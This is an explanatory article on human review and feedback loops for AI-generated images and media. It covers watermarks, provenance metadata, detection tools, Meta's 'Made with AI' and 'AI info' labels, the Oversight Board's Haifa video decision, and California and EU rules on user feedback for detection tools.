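# Human oversight and feedback between developers, deployers and harm experts for AI-generated content

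## Who reviews AI-generated content and who can change the system

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a generative model has produced or substantially altered. Human oversight of this content means that people examine it, before or after its use, and have the power to change, stop or report it. Feedback carries their findings to those who can change the system. Both are needed because the people who notice a problem often work in different organisations from those who can fix its cause. One company trains the model, another business or a private person publishes the result, and the person best able to judge the harm may be a doctor, a child-protection analyst or a fact-checker who works for neither.

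### Three roles and one photograph

Suppose an editor at a local news site needs a picture for an article about flood insurance. The editor uses a company's image generator to make a realistic image of a high street under a metre of water, with two people on a shop roof, and posts it above the article. That night it rains heavily, someone copies the picture into a neighbourhood group, and residents start calling the emergency services about a flood that has not happened.

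The company that trained the image model is the *developer*. (EU lawmakers call whoever places an AI system on the market the "provider".) Its staff can inspect the training data, the filters and, if the company keeps them, the records of what users typed, but they cannot see the article, the weather or the neighbourhood group. They can retrain the model, tighten a filter or change the marks the tool puts into every picture.

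The news site is the *deployer*, a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work or publishes what the system makes. The editor knows the caption and the audience and can take the picture down in a minute, but cannot change how the generator behaves for other customers.

A *harm expert* is a specialist in a particular kind of harm who may work inside or outside a company. Someone who has worked on false images in emergencies would see at once that people will share a realistic disaster scene without its caption, so any warning has to be in the image itself. But this person cannot edit the page that shows the image or the model that generated it.

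In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues divided responsibility similarly for harms of unfair treatment. They argued that companies supplying general-purpose models cannot know most of the uses in advance, and that deployers are closer to real users but will not foresee everything either. They therefore asked suppliers to disclose whom they serve, and deployers to share information about users and evaluate the system in its setting. They preferred these duties to requiring either party to reach a fixed numerical result.

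A company that runs a chatbot on its own model is both developer and deployer, and under the EU's AI Act a deployer who heavily modifies a model can take on a provider's duties as well. Releasing a model for download also reduces the developer's power over it. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4, 2024), a survey of techniques by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that anyone with the source code that runs a model can often switch off its watermarking without retraining anything. The survey divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption, and most of its techniques apply to creation and consumption. The mistake with the flood picture happened at publication, when an editor paired it with a local story.

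### How people learn that AI made the picture

A transparency mechanism is anything that lets people or machines identify content that AI made or altered.

*Provenance metadata* is signed information, attached to a file, about where the file came from and how people have edited it. The image generator uses a secret key to compute a signature over the picture and its description. Anyone's software can check the signature with a matching public key, and any change to the picture or description makes the check fail. An industry coalition, C2PA, publishes an open specification for such metadata. The signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has tampered with it since, but not that the record is true. Many platforms also strip metadata from uploads, partly to protect privacy, so the flood picture may well have reached the neighbourhood group without any.

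A *watermark* is a hidden signal in the content itself, though NIST also uses the word for visible logos. An image generator can shift certain pixels or spatial frequencies too slightly for people to see. A text generator can favour words from a secret list, so that software can later test whether those words appear more often than chance would allow. Watermarks survive copying better than metadata but usually carry less information, because repeating the signal to protect it against cropping leaves less room for data. Researchers have removed image watermarks by adding noise to a picture and then cleaning it up, and paraphrasing weakens watermarks in text.

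A *detection tool* is software that checks whether content carries a developer's marks, or estimates whether AI probably made it. Estimating is much harder. The software looks for statistical traces and returns a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off. NIST cited a 2023 paper in which detectors reached 61% to 70% accuracy on images from generators absent from their training data, and a 2022 paper in which they reached 50% to 62%. Random guessing would score 50% on an even mix of real and synthetic images. A *false positive* is a real photograph that the tool labels as AI-made. A tool with a 1% false-positive rate will mislabel 1,000 of every 100,000 real photographs, so some researchers first fix the rate at about 0.01% and then measure how much synthetic content the tool still catches.

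A *label* is the notice that readers see. It may describe a process ("AI-generated") or warn of an effect ("manipulated"), and readers easily confuse the two. Errors made earlier in the chain show up in the label. In one study that NIST cited, people trusted a piece of media less when its provenance information appeared false or incomplete, even if the media was honest. NIST concluded that if this pattern is widespread, flawed provenance information could do more harm than none.

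### The forms of human review

*Review before publication* is the only form of oversight that can stop a harm before it reaches the public. A person looks at each item and takes responsibility for it. The workload grows with every item, and reviewers tire or fall into automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. Even attentive reviewers can miss a harm. The editor in the flood example looked at the picture and approved it because nothing in the picture itself was wrong.

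*Review of flagged cases* starts when something flags an item, such as a software score or a user's complaint. A first reviewer settles the easy cases and escalates the rest, passing them to someone with more expertise or authority. This focuses reviewers' limited time on the items most likely to have problems. However, a company that reviews only flagged items can learn how often its flags are wrong but not how many problems they miss.

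*Review of random samples* allows reviewers to estimate how common a problem is, because the items are picked by chance. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its profile for generative AI (AI 600-1), suggests sampling a fraction of live traffic and having people mark demeaning content by hand. Random samples can miss rare problems, however. If one image in a thousand has some defect, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it.

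In *expert scoring against written criteria*, several specialists independently rate the same items by the same rules, which lets a developer compare one version of a system with the next. The scores mean little without inter-rater agreement, a measure of how often independent reviewers judge the same item the same way. Low agreement may come from vague criteria or from a question on which competent people differ, and these need different remedies. NIST advises organisations to measure the bias and variance in such human judgements, and to bring in subject specialists for contested concepts such as hateful content.

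*Appeals* come from the people affected by a decision, such as a photographer who asks for a review because a genuine picture was labelled as AI-generated. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists appeals and recourse to humans among its topics for models already in use. NIST goes further and wants organisations to include reports and appeals in the measures they use to evaluate the system. This matters because a successful appeal is a confirmed error, and a company that grants it without recording the error loses that information.

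In *red teaming*, unlike the other kinds of review, reviewers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses, often before release. NIST distinguishes exercises by who takes part: members of the public, specialists in a field such as medicine, a mixture in which specialists check or rewrite the public's prompts, and teams of people working alongside an AI system. It says the quality of the results depends on the testers' background and expertise. In AI 100-4, NIST also cautions that testers tend to look for known weaknesses and that finding a weakness does not by itself fix it.

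### Six steps from a problem to a repair

A *feedback loop* starts with a problem seen in use, moves through review and a decision, and ends with a change to the system and a check that the change worked. The flood picture shows how each of the loop's six steps might go.

1. **Notice.** Someone sees that something is wrong. Here it is a resident who looks out of the window at a dry street.
2. **Report.** That person finds a channel and describes the problem well enough for a stranger to act on it. The resident will probably write to the news site or to whoever runs the neighbourhood group, since nothing in the picture points to the company behind the generator.
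3. **Competent review.** The report reaches someone able to judge it. An engineer may see a well-made image that breaks no rule. A specialist in emergency misinformation sees a picture that will mislead people again in the next storm.
4. **Decision.** Someone with authority settles what to do, including, perhaps, to do nothing. The news site can decide about its page. Only the developer can decide whether realistic disaster scenes should carry a visible mark.
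5. **Change.** The responsible people alter the caption, the policy, the filter, the label or the model.
6. **Check and reply.** They test whether the change worked, look for new errors that it caused, and answer the person who reported the problem.

A path like this can look complete and still fail. If the editor apologises, replaces the picture and thanks the resident but doesn't tell the developer, the developer learns nothing and the next customer gets the same kind of picture. The developer can also fail by collecting thousands of thumbs-down clicks that no competent person reviews.

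The steps make it possible to compare cases that otherwise have little in common, such as a mislabelled photograph and a chatbot's bad medical advice. For each case, one can ask at which step the problem stalled and who had the power to move it to the next one.

### What NIST recommends, and what its advice is worth in 2026

Parts of all six steps are scattered through the generative AI profile's long table of suggested actions. In the most direct of these actions, MS-3.3-005, NIST advises organisations to record and integrate structured feedback about content provenance from operators, users and potentially affected communities, through "user research studies, focus groups, or community forums". It also advises them to find out whether people know that these channels exist. Other actions include surveying how well people understand content labels and using such feedback to design provenance-tracking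 techniques. NIST wants organisations to evaluate the feedback loops between provenance systems and human reviewers, and to update them where needed. It reasons that automated error collection often lacks the context and depth of direct user feedback.

People who monitor reported issues should be able to evaluate them and escalate them promptly. Organisations should update their systems using the problematic content that users report, measure how often they carry out recommendations made after security incidents, and publish reports on the feedback they received and the improvements they made. NIST proposes a minimum set of fields for incident reports, including the system, date, description, impact and people affected.

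NIST's advice in AI 100-4 is narrower. It asks for mechanisms that collect feedback from a diverse set of users once a tool is in use, above all on false positives and on synthetic content that the tool missed. It also says that people can "help resolve uncertain cases", in a passage on training detection software, and elsewhere describes people checking and supplementing a detector's results. The studies NIST cites are a reason not to rely on human judgement too heavily. A 2023 study of text and a 2024 study of images, audio and video both found it no better than chance. In another 2023 study, experienced chatbot users correctly told human from AI answers between 61% and 100% of the time, depending on language and subject. Inspecting the content itself is probably the weakest contribution a human reviewer can make. The resident in the flood example, for instance, settled the case with a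 fact from outside the file.

The profile's larger weakness is that it doesn't say who should do these tasks. NIST states that not every action applies to every organisation and leaves each to work out which do. A developer and a publisher could each read the advice on community feedback and assume the other will gather it. In 2024 NIST also observed that there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents, only public databases that choose what to track case by case. Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) is more specific. The group, which brings together technology companies, academics, civil society and the media, asks both toolmakers and distributors to review their policies every quarter in light of user research, test how people respond to labels, watermarks and metadata, and publish clear procedures for escalation and appeal.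 It based these recommendations on case studies of 18 supporting organisations, which it describes as a limited sample.

All of this is voluntary. The profile accompanies a framework that organisations can choose to adopt, and AI 100-4 is a technical overview that imposes no duties. By contrast, California has written user feedback on detection tools into law, and the EU covers it in a code of practice. NIST wrote the profile under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which, as Raman and colleagues noted, is no longer in force. In August 2026 the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) for the parent framework carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. According to the notice, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

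That instruction applies to the parent framework and does not change the profile's text. However, NIST lists its actions on provenance feedback under a risk called "information integrity", which it defines partly by reference to disinformation and misinformation campaigns. A matching revision of the profile would therefore affect the stated reason for gathering this feedback, whether or not the actions themselves changed. The future of detection work is clearer. In slides from March, NIST (2026) said its tasks under the Action Plan included considering whether to turn its deepfake evaluation programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. Such a benchmark could show how often detection tools err in tests, but a photographer whose picture was wrongly labelled would still need someone to contact about the error.

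## Meta's "Made with AI" label

Photographers on Instagram had to find such a contact themselves in May 2024, when Meta began labelling pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads as "Made with AI". Some of the labelled pictures were ordinary photographs.

The label grew out of a complaint about a misleading video that Meta had left up. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden and his granddaughter exchanging "I Voted" stickers, edited to repeat one moment so that his behaviour looked improper. In *Labeling AI Content* (2025), Meta recounts that its automated system dismissed a report about the clip, a human reviewer upheld the dismissal, and the case then went to the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to hear appeals against its decisions on posts. The Board can overturn such decisions, but, as the human-rights group WITNESS has explained, it can only recommend policy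 changes, which Meta may reject. The Board agreed that the clip broke no rule, because Meta's rule covered only media altered with AI. In February 2024 it recommended that Meta label, rather than remove, AI-altered media that could mislead people.

That same month, Meta announced in *Labeling AI-Generated Images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2024) that it would look for technical signals of AI generation in posted images and label those that had them. Over the following year, when many elections were due, it expected to learn what sort of transparency people valued most. The signals indicate that someone used an AI tool, not that the image may mislead, and this difference caused much of the trouble that followed.

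### How a speck of dust became a label

*Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024), published by the photography site PetaPixel, includes a street photo from Istanbul that received the label after a single speck of dust was removed with Generative Fill, an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop. Another photographer, Peter Yan, asked the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, on Threads why a real photo of Mount Fuji had the same label.

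Whether removing a speck led to a label depended on both Adobe and Meta. Generative Fill covers the speck with new pixels from Firefly, Adobe's family of image models, and Photoshop records this in the file's metadata. *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as 'Made With AI'* (PetaPixel, 2024) found C2PA flags, a C2PA signature and the name "Adobe Firefly" in the metadata of a labelled picture, but none of these in a picture edited with Generative Remove, another of Adobe's AI tools. Only Adobe could fix that inconsistency or make Photoshop record in plain terms how much of a picture an AI tool had replaced.

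The metadata can be lost when the photographer saves the file for posting. When PetaPixel pasted its cleaned-up picture into a blank document and saved that, Instagram added no label. A photographer who knew about the metadata could avoid the label this way or by using an older retouching tool, but many did not know about it. Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*, which draws on company reports, describes one social media platform's finding that many creators were unaware they had done any AI editing.

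When someone uploads a picture, Instagram's software searches the file for signs of an AI tool. In the spring of 2024, Meta could apply the same "Made with AI" label to a retouched photograph as to a picture generated from a text prompt. Meta could have ignored small retouches, asked the photographer a question before adding the label, chosen wording that suited both kinds of picture, or offered a way to object. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, tried to untick the label on one of his pictures and could not.

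In the dust-speck case, every program seems to have worked as intended. Photoshop's record was accurate and Instagram's software recognised it. A test of the detection software would have counted the result as correct, since an AI tool had changed some pixels. The error appeared only when a person read "Made with AI" on a photograph taken with a camera, which is why photographers noticed it and a software test might not have.

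### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta responded within weeks. In late June it said it was taking recent feedback into account (PetaPixel, *Meta is 'Evaluating' After Backlash Against Instagram's 'Made With AI' Tags*, 2024). In July it changed the wording to "AI info", explaining that the labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations and didn't always provide enough context" (Engadget, *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*).

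Meta described the episode in a case study that Partnership on AI (2024) released that November. According to the summary, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta found that even content with minor AI edits was getting the label, which surprised many creators. It chose "AI info" to cover both content made with AI tools and content only edited with them.

The new label, "AI info", was harder to call false, mainly because it claimed less. In *Is that Instagram photo AI?* (2024), Laptop Mag called it more inclusive but much vaguer about how anyone had used AI. Viewers who tapped it found the same explanation as before, that the picture might be wholly generated or a photograph edited with a tool such as Generative Fill. The trigger had not changed either. A photographer writing for Fstoppers, a photography site, posted a picture taken for a skincare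 client, and it still got the label because of a tiny clean-up of the hair with Generative Fill.

In September 2024, Meta kept the visible label on wholly generated content and would add whether the label came from the user's disclosure or from detection. For content that people had edited with AI, Meta moved the label into the post's menu. In *Meta is relocating the AI info label*, the newsletter Data Phoenix objected that AI edits vary widely. Someone may use Generative Fill to widen a real photograph or to add people who were never there, and Meta now put the notice for both in the menu, so some viewers would conclude that a manipulated picture was genuine.

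Meta replied that the new placement better reflected how much people had used AI. It had also argued in its case study, which Partnership on AI quotes in *Towards Responsible AI Content*, that AI would soon be "meaningfully embedded" in most of what people see online. If so, putting a prominent label on every touched-up picture would soon mean labeling nearly everything. That is a fair argument against the label of May 2024, but it does not answer the objection about the added people, because the amount of editing is a poor guide to whether an edit deceives. Erasing one person from a crowd, for example, changes few pixels but may change what the picture is evidence of.

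Meta later published some figures on how people used the label, for 29 days in October 2024:

| | Times the label appeared | Clicks and similar actions | Appearances per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | over 380 billion | over 26 million | about 14,600 |
| Instagram | over 1 trillion | over 60 million | about 16,700 |
| Threads | over 150 million | over 480,000 | about 310 |

Meta called this engagement notable. The appearances include every time someone scrolled past a label, so a low rate is expected, but very few people seem to see an explanation that requires a tap. Meta did not report how many labels were wrong, how many people disputed one, or whether viewers understood "AI info" better than "Made with AI". This information would show whether the July correction worked.

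### Describing a process and warning of a deception

The edited Biden clip needed a label warning of deception, but it would have been ineligible for a label disclosing the use of AI. The Istanbul photograph was eligible for the AI label but didn't need a warning of deception. According to Partnership on AI, an AI-made image of an astronaut on the moon without a helmet could lead people to think that humans can breathe there, while an AI edit that sharpens the stars may make a picture more accurate.

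Partnership on AI reported that many people read labels meant as neutral technical descriptions as verdicts of "true" or "false". This explains the photographers' anger better than the label's literal wording does, since they took "Made with AI" as an accusation. It also explains the concern in Google's contribution to the same series, *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, that labeling only whether AI was involved can sometimes make people worse at judging what to trust. Google recommends prominent labels where deceptive content poses a high risk of harm.

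*Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) randomly assigned 911 people to one of ten label designs or a control group and showed them social media posts. The designs varied in tone, colour and icon, position and level of detail. Labels made people more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited a post, but trust in the labels varied significantly. So a platform can easily change what people believe about a picture's origin, but getting them to trust the label is harder.

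Labels can also affect how people treat unlabelled content. In comments on labelling, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, cited recent research suggesting that deepfake labels remind people of deepfakes and so make them less willing to share accurate news. It also warned that when some content is labelled, people may take a missing label as proof that a human made the rest. In the study behind NIST's warning about provenance, false or incomplete information similarly lowered trust even in honest media. The dust-speck photograph is a similar case, because its viewers learned that AI had played a part but not how small that part was.

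Partnership on AI's proposed remedy is to label edits that are "material", meaning those that change what the content conveys. It lists typical material uses, including content about elections and current events, photorealistic content, and changes that show people doing or saying things they did not. Colour correction, noise removal and photographers' cosmetic touches are usually immaterial. Partnership on AI concedes that a complete definition is probably impossible, since colour correction becomes material when someone uses it to change a politician's skin colour. Tech Policy Press noted in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* that content made without AI can also be inaccurate or harmful.

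Software can find the name of a tool in a file, but deciding whether an edit is material usually takes someone who knows the subject. Process labels are therefore easy to apply to hundreds of millions of posts, while warning labels need human reviewers. Meta has both kinds, and a war in 2025 tested its warning labels.

### The Oversight Board and the Haifa video

Meta applies three labels to manipulated media. Its software can add "AI info" automatically, but only to still images, as the Board disclosed in an earlier case about an alleged audio call to rig elections in Iraqi Kurdistan. Video and audio get this label when users declare that they used AI. According to its help pages, Meta requires that declaration for realistic video and sound but not for images. The other two labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", are warnings for content that could seriously deceive the public on an important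 matter. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply them, after someone has escalated the post.

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that posed as a news source and had 161,000 followers posted a video of ruined buildings with the caption "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". Fact-checkers at the news agency Agence France-Presse had identified a nearly identical TikTok video as AI-made. According to the Oversight Board, six users reported the post nine times in all, but Meta's software never put it high enough in the queue for a person to look at it. Another program sent it to outside fact-checkers the same day, but they had more flagged posts than they could check and never reached it. The video got more than 700,000 views. Several commenters said it was AI-generated.

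One of the users who had reported the post appealed to the Board. Meta's policy staff examined the video only after the Board took the case, and they decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter. They had not treated it as harmful misinformation, partly because no outside expert had flagged it to them. The Board called this unacceptable, because many of Meta's partner organisations were telling the Board that the company had become less responsive to them. The Board's questions also led Meta to investigate the page, which had been eligible to earn money from its audience, and to disable three accounts behind it.

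In March 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the video without a "High Risk AI" label. Its summary, *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, asks Meta to change its whole approach to AI content. The full decision explains that the existing system fails because people can easily strip metadata from an image before posting it, and a page that pretends to be a news outlet will not declare its use of AI. The Board was also concerned by reports that only some of the output of Meta's own AI tools had C2PA credentials and the right labels. Some members thought even a warning label was too weak, because Meta does not reduce the spread of posts that have one and only shows a pop-up to people who try to share them.

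Labels that depend on metadata and honest declarations mostly go on posts by people who have no reason to hide anything. A photographer who leaves Photoshop's metadata in a file gets a label, while someone who posts a fake video of a missile strike can avoid one by not declaring it.

The Board made seven recommendations. Meta had 60 days to respond and did so on 8 May 2026:

| What the Board recommended | Meta's response |
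|---|---|
| A separate set of public rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Finding dangerous misinformation in crises without waiting for outside partners | Says its existing processes already cover this |
| C2PA credentials that users can see, at scale | Partly implemented |
| Stronger detection tools for images, audio and video | Partly implemented |
| Provenance data and invisible watermarks on everything Meta's AI tools make | Partly implemented |
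| Much more frequent use of the two "High Risk" labels | Assessing whether it is feasible |
| Published penalties for users who fail to declare AI content | Assessing whether it is feasible |

Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, was unimpressed by most of these replies in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. Meta had said that it prepares lists of harmful claims with experts before critical events so that it can act on those claims at scale. Mansour replied that this only helps in crises that Meta can predict. He also noted that Meta had been assessing the feasibility of a few earlier recommendations for more than two years, although by his count it has carried out 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021 in full or in part.

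The recommendation about "High Risk" labels matters most for the Haifa video, but it is also among the most expensive because a trained person must decide on each label. Photographers got new wording in about two months. They had followers and a trade press, and Meta could settle their complaint by changing two or three words. The six people who reported the Haifa video had only a report button, and the Board's files suggest that nobody read their reports until one of the six appealed.

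### Testing a label before its release

The European Commission tested its labels on users before it issued them. On 10 June 2026 it published a set of free icons for publishers and other deployers, along with a voluntary code of practice to help companies meet the AI Act's transparency duties, which took effect on 2 August. The basic icon shows the letters "AI", and the other two mark fully generated content and human-made content partly modified with AI.

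In *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content*, the Commission states that user testing informed the design and that performance "improved across all measures" when a text label such as "modified" accompanied the basic icon. According to Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*, the tests took place across member states and examined whether people noticed the icons and found them clear. The Commission's page does not give the number of participants, the measures used or the size of the improvement, so outside readers cannot tell how much the added word helped. The result is still plausible, and it fits the complaint that "AI info" was too vague.

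The Commission also did not require the more informative version, which performed better in its own tests. *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026), from the trade site PPC Land, summarises an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, which found that the code requires only the letters "AI" and encourages an additional word. The firm suggested copyright as one reason, because calling a work "generated" may imply that it has no human author, and copyright law does not protect such works. Publishers who use the bare icon will give readers about as much information as Meta's "AI info" did.

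Testing of this kind would have caught only half of Meta's problem, because it shows whether people understand "Made with AI" next to a picture but not which pictures the software will label. Finding that out requires making ordinary edits in common programs, posting the results and seeing which ones get a label. Meta could have done this with a few hundred files before the launch, as PetaPixel did with a handful afterwards.

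For images, audio and video, the AI Act requires deployers to disclose only deepfakes, which it defines as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A photograph with one dust speck removed probably falls outside that definition, whatever Photoshop wrote into the file. The Commission does count a real photograph of an empty flat as a deepfake if someone has used AI to add furniture. Whoever publishes the picture has to judge whether it would mislead viewers. That person knows exactly what the edit changed, but may have a reason to understate it.

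## User feedback on AI detection tools in California and the EU

A viewer who doubts a publisher's disclosure about a picture can sometimes check the file with a detection tool from the developer of an image generator. The tool is sometimes wrong, and its users are often the first to notice. A photographer may find that it flags her own photograph as made by the developer's generator, or a fact-checker may get no match for an image he watched someone generate. Since August 2026, California has required developers to collect user reports of such errors. The drafters of an EU code of practice, which companies began signing that summer, called these reports valuable but did not require developers to ask for them.

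### A one-sentence duty in California

The California AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, became operative on 2 August 2026. It covers images, video and audio but not text. A developer must embed a hidden mark in its generator's output that records the company, the system and the time, and must offer a free tool that detects the mark. The user uploads a file or pastes a link, and the tool reports whether that developer's system created or altered the content. The tool need not recognise other companies' output, so a negative result means only that one company's marks are missing. Someone who does not know where a picture came from may have to try several tools.

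The feedback duty is a single sentence. The original wording, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2*, requires a developer to collect user feedback on how well the tool works and "incorporate relevant feedback into any attempt to improve the efficacy of the tool".

Companies must collect feedback from the first day, but they are required to use it only when they try to improve the tool. A company that makes no attempt to improve a poor tool can therefore leave the reports unused without breaking this rule. The rule also lets companies judge which reports are relevant. It sets no deadline and does not require a reply to the person who gave the feedback or a review by someone who understands the subject.

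In practice, few developers can leave a detection tool unchanged, because a new version of a generator may carry a different watermark that the tool must be updated to detect. Each update is arguably an attempt to improve the tool, so a government lawyer could ask what users had reported and what the engineers did about it. Only California's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that gave users no way to send feedback for thirty days could owe $150,000.

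### What SB 1000 changed

SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect at once, less than two months after the act it amends did. The enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) keeps the sentence that sets out the feedback duty and changes only the name of the tool, from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, since the tool checks for one developer's marks and cannot tell in general whether AI made a picture.

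The original act covered only developers with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 drops this threshold, so even a three-person company with a public image generator now needs a feedback channel. Instead of building its own detection tool, the company may send users to someone else's, provided that tool complies with the same section and can read the company's marks. This is a sensible relief for small firms, but it means feedback may have to pass between two companies. A wrong result can come from a faulty tool, which the tool's owner must repair, or from a badly embedded mark, which only the developer can repair. Lawmakers did not specify how a report sent to one company should reach the other.

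The tool also no longer has to detect "minor modifications", which include cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes to brightness, contrast or colour. The list does not include removing a speck of dust with Generative Fill, so the Istanbul photograph that Instagram labelled in 2024 would still count as altered. But the hidden mark must now show whether the system created or altered the content, a distinction that "Made with AI" did not make. California's exemption also covers some deceptive edits, such as Partnership on AI's example of a harmful colour correction that changes a politician's skin colour. A user might complain that the tool missed this edit, but the tool would still comply with the law.

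SB 1000 also ends the requirement that developers offer users a visible label for generated content. *SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the bill's June hearing, gives the reasoning of the bill's author, Senator Becker, who worried, like AlgoSoc, that people would take unlabelled content to be authentic. Without a visible label, however, viewers have less reason to open a verification tool, and people who don't check a picture won't report a wrong result.

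Lawmakers were far more precise about feedback between companies. If a developer discovers that an identifiable licensee has modified its system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If no report arrives, the developer must inform the Attorney General, who has to set up a channel for such messages. *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, described the bill while it was pending and listed only a shorter deadline for revoking the licence. The enacted text gives the licensee a chance to fix the fault first.

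Developers have no duty to look for such violations, so they will often depend on outsiders to notice them, such as a user who finds no mark in a picture that plainly came from a licensee's app. There is no deadline for anyone to read that user's message.

### Which files a company may keep

People tend to check pictures that matter to them. A woman who finds a sexual picture of herself online, and wants to know whether a particular generator made it, may have to hand that picture to the company behind the generator. A journalist may upload a photograph that would identify a source. Both versions of the Californian section therefore limit what a company may keep, but they do it differently:

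| | Original wording | After SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information about the tool's users | The company may not collect or keep it, apart from contact details | The company may not collect, use, keep, sell or share it beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the act |
| Contact details of people who send feedback | Allowed if the user opts in, and only for evaluating and improving the tool | Allowed if the user opts in, and only for communicating with that user |
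| Submitted files | The company may not keep them longer than the section makes necessary | No separate limit, but the limit on personal information covers what the files contain |
| Personal information that the tool finds in a file | The tool may not show it | The tool may show it if the person concerned has expressly consented |
| Access to the tool | No rule on personal information as a condition | The company may not demand more personal information than is strictly necessary |

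The new rule is broader for personal information, because it also covers using, selling and sharing it, but looser for everything else. For example, if the tool wrongly flags a photograph of an empty beach, the company can probably keep the file and study it.

A wrongly flagged portrait is a harder case. The company could argue that it must keep the portrait to "incorporate" the feedback, as the same section requires. A prosecutor could reply that a written description is enough. The opt-in does not settle the matter, because it covers contacting users and does not address those who would willingly provide the file. Until a court or the Attorney General resolves the question, a cautious company will ask users for written descriptions instead of images.

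The Assembly privacy committee's analysis discusses each of these limits, but its lists of existing duties and proposed changes both omit the feedback sentence. This may explain why the two rules are only loosely coordinated. The committee recorded no opposition to the bill. TechNet, a technology industry group, and Disability Rights California said they would support it if lawmakers amended it.

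Disability groups probably influenced one later change. The June version of the bill required the hidden mark to state whether a system mainly serves as assistive technology. The enacted law postpones the whole act for such systems until 2029 and requires that statement only from then on. Without the delay, every recording of a person who speaks through a synthetic voice could have carried a generator's mark, a problem that engineers who test marks on sample files might not think of.

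### "Will" and "encouraged" in the EU code

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, developers must ensure that software can recognise content from their systems as AI-made, and deployers must disclose deepfakes and some published text. Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which sets out ways to meet these duties. Section 1 is for developers and Section 2 is for deployers. In each section, "will" marks something that signatories must do and the authorities monitor, "encouraged" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks an option.

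| Subject | What signatories "will" do | What is optional |
|---|---|---|
| Detection tool (developers) | Offer one, generally free of charge | Build it into platforms |
| Accuracy (developers) | Measure error rates on varied samples | Study whether people understand the results |
| User feedback on the tool (developers) | No commitment to collect it | Use feedback that users opt in to give |
| Shortcomings that others report (developers) | Monitor substantiated ones and correct them | Bring independent experts into testing |
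| Channel for reporting wrong labels (deployers) | No commitment to have one | Provide one |
| Substantiated reports of wrong labels (deployers) | Review them, and remedy breaches without undue delay | |

In Section 1, signatories acknowledge only in a recital, part of the explanatory preamble, that end users' reports on marking and detection are "a valuable source of information" for improving them. The commitments that follow do not require signatories to collect these reports. A signatory could offer a tool with no feedback form and still comply, but California would not allow this.

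Measure 4.2 comes closest to a duty. Signatories will monitor "substantiated compliance shortcomings" that their own staff identify or "relevant third parties" report, and take corrective action. Unlike the Californian provision, this requires a repair even if the company had not planned one. But a single wrong result is not necessarily a compliance shortcoming, because signatories have to show low error rates and the drafters set no figure for "low". A photographer whose picture the tool misidentifies would need other people's files to show a pattern of errors.

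Organisations are better placed than individual users to find patterns in a tool's errors. Signatories will give fact-checkers, news media, researchers and civil society groups free access with no limit on the number of files. A fact-checking group can run five thousand pictures of known origin through a tool and report its error rate, which is much harder to dismiss than an anecdote.

Watermark detection is less reliable for plain text, so signatories may restrict its use to verified experts, including educational institutions. The people who know most about an error may therefore not see it. For example, a university could run a student's essay through the tool, but the student, who knows whether she wrote it, could not.

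The arrangement is reversed for deployers. Under Measure 2.3 of Section 2, signatories will review substantiated reports of wrong labels, but are only encouraged to provide a channel for such reports. If the invented flood picture on the local news site shows a real high street, it is probably a deepfake in the legal sense and needs a label. If the site were a signatory, a resident who reported the missing label with evidence could expect it to add one without undue delay. The site would still have no duty to tell the developer of the image generator about the report.

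A photographer whose genuine picture is labelled as AI-generated has a weaker complaint than someone reporting a missing label. The signatory has to review her report but has to remedy only breaches of the duty to disclose, and an unnecessary label does not obviously breach that duty.

### Who has signed, and since when the rules apply

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed Section 1 and 219 had signed Section 2 (European Commission, 2026). The total is 266, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed Section 1. The signatories of Section 2 include news outlets, seven offices of the advertising agency McCann and the European Court of Auditors, but not Meta or OpenAI. Because Meta did not sign Section 2, Measure 2.3 does not help a photographer who disputes a label on Instagram.

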